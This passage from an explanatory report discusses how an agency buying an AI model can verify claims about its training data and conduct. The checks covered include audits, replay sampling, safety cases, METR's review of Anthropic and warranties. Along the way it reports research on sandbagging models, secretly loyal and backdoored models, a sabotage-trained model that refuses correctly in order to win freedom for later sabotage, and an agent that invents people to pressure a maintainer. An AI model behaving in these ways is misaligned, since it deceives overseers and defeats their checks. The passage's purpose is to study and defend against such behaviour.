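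In the sandbagging game, the auditors also accused all three harmless models at first, partly because the opposing team had given them odd habits as a distraction. An odd habit is a reason to investigate, but not proof of a hidden purpose. Sandbagging was easier to remove than to detect. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so improvement alone didn't identify a sandbagger.

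In AuditBench, the AI auditor's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted a behaviour. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Tools for examining the models' internals did worse than the best questioning tools, unlike in the original game. None of the tools searched the training data, so AuditBench isn't evidence against the value of having it.

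One questioning tool did recover something about the data. It made a model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model kept producing users who said they worked at Anthropic. That led the AI auditor to the model's hidden behaviour of giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that worked on all seven AuditBench models the researchers tested. They had screened 13 models and dropped six that didn't show their supposed behaviour clearly enough when prompted. The result is encouraging, but it covers only behaviours that appear reliably once someone has found the cue.

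The secret loyalty experiments give the clearest comparison between questioning a model and reading its data. Lamerton and Roger's five standard questioning methods found nothing when the auditor didn't know which politician the model favoured, even if the auditor knew the cue. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best method succeeded in 17% of attempts on one of the three main models and less often on the others.

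Lamerton and Roger then had another model read 100 random conversations from each training set and rate how worrying each one was. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were poisoned. When about 3% of the data was poisoned, one of the three worst-rated conversations was. One real example is enough to start an investigation. But a small sample would still miss very rare poison, and a reader might not detect subliminal learning at all.

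### A contributor who earned trust

A person's long record of good work can also mislead people. Many versions of the Linux operating system include XZ Utils, a free compression program. From late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful improvements to it. Other accounts, possibly run by the same person or group, criticized the maintainer, Lasse Collin, as too slow and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden backdoor.

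Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor the following month while investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. Most Linux systems had not yet adopted the affected versions. The backdoor accepted commands only from the holder of a secret key, so ordinary testers could never have triggered it, as in Goldwasser's construction.

Jia Tan's two years of useful work were good evidence of skill but poor evidence of honest intentions, because a patient attacker needed to do the same work to gain control. The code's provenance would have been more informative, because part of the malicious code was in the packages that Jia Tan released but not in the project's public source history. Comparing the two could have exposed the difference.

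The AISI agent used the same tactic, inventing people to pressure a maintainer, but over days instead of years. An AI system might also behave well to gain trust. In one of Treutlein and colleagues' test conversations, a model trained to sabotage Anthropic considered whether it was being tested, and reasoned that following the security rules might win it more freedom for sabotage later. It then correctly refused an unauthorised request. The researchers had trained this model on documents describing its sabotage, so the example shows only that such reasoning is possible. But an auditor who counted correct refusals would have scored this refusal as a success.

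### Does conduct reveal character?

People routinely infer character from conduct. If a colleague hands in a lost wallet, we expect her to be honest with her expenses, though courts limit this kind of reasoning. Some people apply it to AI systems. They argue that a model that has been candid and careful in thousands of conversations has probably acquired a general disposition to be so, and will show it in new situations.

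Experiments support part of this. Jan Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code could start giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. The rebuilt model from the auditing game exploited flaws it had read about, even though its later training had never rewarded exploiting them. Some of the models trained to sabotage Anthropic's coding work also gave the company worse answers to questions. Traits can spread from one kind of task to another, so misconduct in one area is a reason to worry about others.

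One bad act can reveal more about an AI system's disposition than many good ones, because the system may not yet have had occasion to behave badly. The same saboteurs behaved normally on most work unrelated to Anthropic, and the secretly loyal models acted as ordinary assistants until they encountered their trigger.

The main objection to the argument is that judging people this way depends on what humans have in common. Most people find it a strain to keep up a false character for years. They feel guilt, fear losing their friends and often give themselves away when they lie. We also know from experience roughly which qualities go together in people, but nobody has comparable grounds for assuming that an AI system with good manners has good aims. Developers also train models to give answers people approve of, so a model would probably sound friendly and candid whatever else it had learned.

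Defenders can reply that verifiers can examine an AI system in ways they can't examine a person. Verifiers can put identical copies in the same situation a thousand times, change one detail, inspect the internal numbers, and sometimes read all its training data. These are good reasons to examine the system and its data, but they give no reason to trust the system's manner.

The objection also doesn't affect the arithmetic of a clean record, which applies to light bulbs as well as clerks and assumes only that the system and its tasks stay the same. Shared human nature matters when someone extends the record to a new kind of task. An agency that promotes a reliable clerk from drafting letters to approving payments can draw on long experience of how people handle such promotions. If it gives its model the same new powers, it has only the model's record of 3,000 clean letters, which includes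 no payments.

An AI system's mistakes can also spread further than a person's. If one clerk has a weakness, the others probably don't share it. But every copy of a model has the same weights, so a phrase that sets off a hidden behaviour in one copy could set it off in all of them on the same day.

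## Reaching a decision when the checks are incomplete

The agency still has to decide whether to use the model. By now it may have a declaration, a signed manifest, a partial replay of training and 3,000 good letters, but each is relevant to only some of the maker's claims. In the table, "support" means a good result makes the claim more likely, and "refute" means a bad result can show it to be false.

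| Check | Inclusion claim | Exclusion claim | Process claim | Conduct claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's declaration | Support, if it names the data | Refute; weak support | Weak support | Nothing |
| Signed manifest and a search of its files | Weak support | Refute; support for the declared files only | Both, for filtering steps | Nothing |
| Canary or long extracted passage | Support | Refute | Nothing | Nothing |
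| Test for a parent model | Support, for the parent's data | Refute | Both, for the starting model | Nothing |
| Replay of sampled segments | Both | Both, depending on the violation | Both | Nothing |
| Cryptographic proof or signing chip | Support | Support, for the proven run | Support | Support, if it identifies the model in use |
| Audit from the inside | Both | Both, with enough access | Both | Both, up to the audit's date |
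| Developer's past conduct | Weak, both ways | Weak, both ways | Weak, both ways | Both |
| AI system's own record | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Both, for similar tasks |

### What a clean replay is worth

The agency can roughly quantify its doubt. The numbers below are illustrative, except for the sampling arithmetic. The agency starts by assuming a 20% chance that the maker trained on data outside the declared corpus, or odds of 0.25.

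The maker then produces a signed manifest that matches its files. An honest maker would always manage this and a liar would nine times in ten, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9. The odds that the maker is lying fall only slightly, to 0.225, which is a probability of 18.4%.

Next, an auditor picks three of the run's 18 segments at random, retrains them and finds nothing wrong. An honest run would always pass this check, but a dishonest run's chance of passing depends on how the undeclared data was spread across the segments.

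| Where a cheating maker would have put the data | Chance of a clean replay | Chance that the claim is false, after a clean replay |
|---|---|---|
| In nine of the 18 segments | 10% | 2.3% |
| In one segment | 83% | 15.8% |
| In every segment, but too thinly to exceed the tolerance for noise | 100% | 18.4% |

The same clean result is therefore strong evidence against one kind of cheating and no evidence against another. If the agency thinks the first two kinds are equally likely and ignores the third, its doubt falls to 9.5%. Nearly nine-tenths of that doubt is about a single tampered segment, so replaying three more segments would lower it only to about 7%.

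Pirated books could also be inside the declared corpus, where replay can't find them. Suppose the agency sees a 20% chance that the developer used pirated books, made up of a 15% chance that they are in declared files nobody has searched and a 5% chance that they are in undeclared data. Searching the files would catch 90% of violations of the first kind, and a replay would catch 90% of the second. If the agency runs only the replay and finds nothing, the 20% falls to 16%. If it runs only the search and finds nothing, it falls to 7.5%, and if it runs both and finds nothing, to 2.4%. An agency that can afford only one of these checks should choose the search.

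### Evidence that shares a source

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if each ratio takes account of the evidence already counted. For a manifest $M$ and an audit report $A$, with $F$ meaning that the claim is false and $T$ that it is true, the combined ratio is

$$\frac{P(M,A\mid F)}{P(M,A\mid T)}=\frac{P(M\mid F)}{P(M\mid T)}\times\frac{P(A\mid M,F)}{P(A\mid M,T)}$$

If the auditor only reported what the manifest listed, the report would be the same whether or not the manifest was complete. The last fraction is then 1, and the agency's doubt stays at 18.4%. An agency that mistook this audit for an independent one with a ratio of 0.1 would think its doubt had fallen to 2.2%. The agency can avoid this mistake by asking the auditor what the report would have contained if the manifest had left something out.

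Apollo's work at OpenAI shows a subtler form of the problem. Mowshowitz lists the four claims that Apollo will assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim depends on the fourth, because a lack of observed attempts would mean much less if a model could hide its reasoning.

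A similar problem arises when Apollo can publish an employee's remark only if OpenAI confirms it. A reassuring remark then adds little to OpenAI's own assurances, but an embarrassing one adds more because OpenAI had a reason not to confirm it.

### Writing the argument down

People can easily lose track of which conclusion depends on which document. Safety engineers deal with this by writing an *assurance case*, an argument that leads from evidence to a claim and lists its assumptions. An assurance case about safety is called a *safety case*. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems have used them since.

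The agency's claim might be that nobody trained the model on books from a pirate library. Its case would need four supporting claims:

1. The declared corpus contains no such books. (Evidence: a search of the files against a catalogue.)
2. The maker trained on nothing else. (Evidence: replay, and an account of the computing used.)
3. The model started from random weights, or the first two claims also hold for the older model it started from. (Evidence: the training record.)
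4. The model on the agency's computers is the one that the auditor examined. (Evidence: matching hashes.)

The case also assumes that the catalogue is reasonably complete and that the auditor searched the same files used in the replay. A published root hash can help show whether the two checks used the same files.

Reviewers call a specific doubt about such a case a *defeater*. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) grades defeaters on whether they identify what is in doubt, where in the argument the doubt arises, and why. "The data may be unreliable" would score badly. "The catalogue lists only English editions, so the search behind claim 1 would have missed translated novels" gives the maker a specific objection to answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording each doubt's reasons, assumptions and severity, even if reviewers dismiss it, so that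 others can check the dismissal.

A case can be acceptable even if some doubts remain unresolved. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) leaves several unresolved in its example. One is that nobody derived the case's target of 1 in 10,000. Another is that using AI agents may change employees' behavior in ways nobody can foresee. The paper rates this second doubt as serious and says further evidence can't resolve it.

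### A reviewer at work

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 shows how to challenge a developer's argument. Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

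In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the objections fall on different parts of the argument:

- *An assumption.* Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for automation in every other field. METR thought this was probably right, but Anthropic had given no argument for it.
- *The evidence.* The lowest answer on offer was "<50% chance", so an employee who chose it could have meant 1% or 49%. Five employees first gave other answers, and Anthropic followed up with those five, which might have nudged them towards lower estimates. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges.
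- *The inference.* Even if a model can't fully automate AI research, it might speed it up enough to be dangerous.

One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. A weak argument can have a true conclusion, so a buyer who finds a flaw in the maker's argument should look for independent evidence before rejecting the claim. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of this review. It did not use that right or ask for redactions, but readers would not have seen a review that it had blocked.

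More broadly, Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers have mostly written safety cases to justify releasing a finished model, whereas engineers in other industries build the case from the start of a project and change the design as they find hazards. In one AI example, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests on test results, with no argument connecting the two. A safety case written to justify a release can become "paper safety", an exercise in approving what the company had already decided. Timing matters even more for training data, because a case written after training can't supply records that nobody kept.

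### Acting on the doubt that remains

Feakins and colleagues explain that in safety engineering, a *risk owner* decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. The agency should name an official to make this decision. The right choice depends on the stakes, which are lower for the letters than for a plan to let the model read citizens' records and approve payments.

The agency should demand a commitment from the maker before the next training run. The maker can't recreate missing records of the old run, but before it trains the next version, it can publish a root hash and calculate its random seed from the data. It can also agree to keep checkpoints for replay. These steps cost little, so the agency could buy the current model for a year to handle letters and make renewal depend on them. For payments, the agency should wait for the new version, because a promise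 about the next model is no reason to trust the current one.

OpenAI has moved towards similar requirements for its own training. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines include reviewing training datasets manually and storing agents' records so that nobody can edit them later. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should each be able to veto a run, and that the company should be able to trace where a misaligned model's outputs went, including into training data. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company had introduced safety cases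 and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage. The managers with a veto would work for OpenAI, so an outside buyer would still want to see the documents.

*The agency can buy more checks.* Suppose its doubt is 16%, and a further check would cost $50,000 and catch 90% of the remaining violations. If a violation would cost the agency $L$ dollars, the check saves an average of $0.16 \times 0.9 \times L$, as long as the agency would act on a bad result. For letters, with an invented loss of $200,000, the average saving is $28,800, so the check isn't worth buying. For payments, with a loss of $10 million, the saving is $1.44 million. The check breaks even at a loss of about $350,000. British safety regulation is stricter. It expects those responsible for a risk to keep reducing it until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement, which is a sensible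 standard for the payments.

*Limiting use.* Besides checking models at a gate, Tan and colleagues would give AI systems the fewest permissions they need, restrict their access to files and the internet, and log what they do. For letters, the agency can do most of this by keeping the model offline and having staff approve each draft. These limits reduce the harm a backdoor could do, but they don't affect a copyright claim over the training data. With payments, the limits may remove the reason for buying the model, since a person who properly checks every payment does much of the work the model was bought to do.

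A buyer that can't fully check a training corpus can use the contract to shift some of the risk to the maker. A *warranty* is a promise that a statement is true, which lets the buyer claim damages if it is false. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover particular losses, such as the cost of an author's lawsuit. A maker that never looked for pirated books can safely warrant that the corpus contains none "to the best of the maker's knowledge", but an unqualified warranty gives it a reason to search before signing.

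A maker's willingness to sign is some evidence that its data is clean. If 80% of makers with clean data would sign an unqualified warranty and 40% of other makers would, a signature should lower the agency's estimate of the chance that the data is not clean from 16% to about 9%. The signature is evidence only if the maker has something to lose. A $10 million indemnity from a company worth $2 million is worth at most $2 million, so the agency should ask for insurance or a guarantee from a parent company.

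The seller's standard terms may also cancel the promise. In March 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), a federal purchasing agency, proposed a clause that would have overridden sellers' own terms on AI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). GSA published a revised version in June, which was still a proposal in July (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). PubKGroup reports that the revised version would forbid contractors to train models on government data, require notice of incidents within 72 hours, and pass relevant duties down to subcontractors. These terms mainly protect the data an agency puts into a model, so a buyer worried about pirated books would have to add a warranty covering the maker's training data.

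For letters, a good warranty and indemnity may be enough, because the likely losses are legal bills and the cost of switching to another model. They are much less useful for payments, because compensation can't make leaked medical or tax records private again.

When deciding whether to decline the model, the agency should compare it with the real alternatives, which may include a rival whose maker has allowed no checks at all. For letters, the agency loses little by declining if a model with openly documented data would do the job, or if staff can keep writing the letters themselves. A maker's unexplained refusal to let anyone search the corpus, even in confidence, would then be reason enough to choose another supplier. For payments, the agency should decline if a hidden fault could do serious harm before anyone noticed and no available check would reveal it, however well the model writes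 letters.
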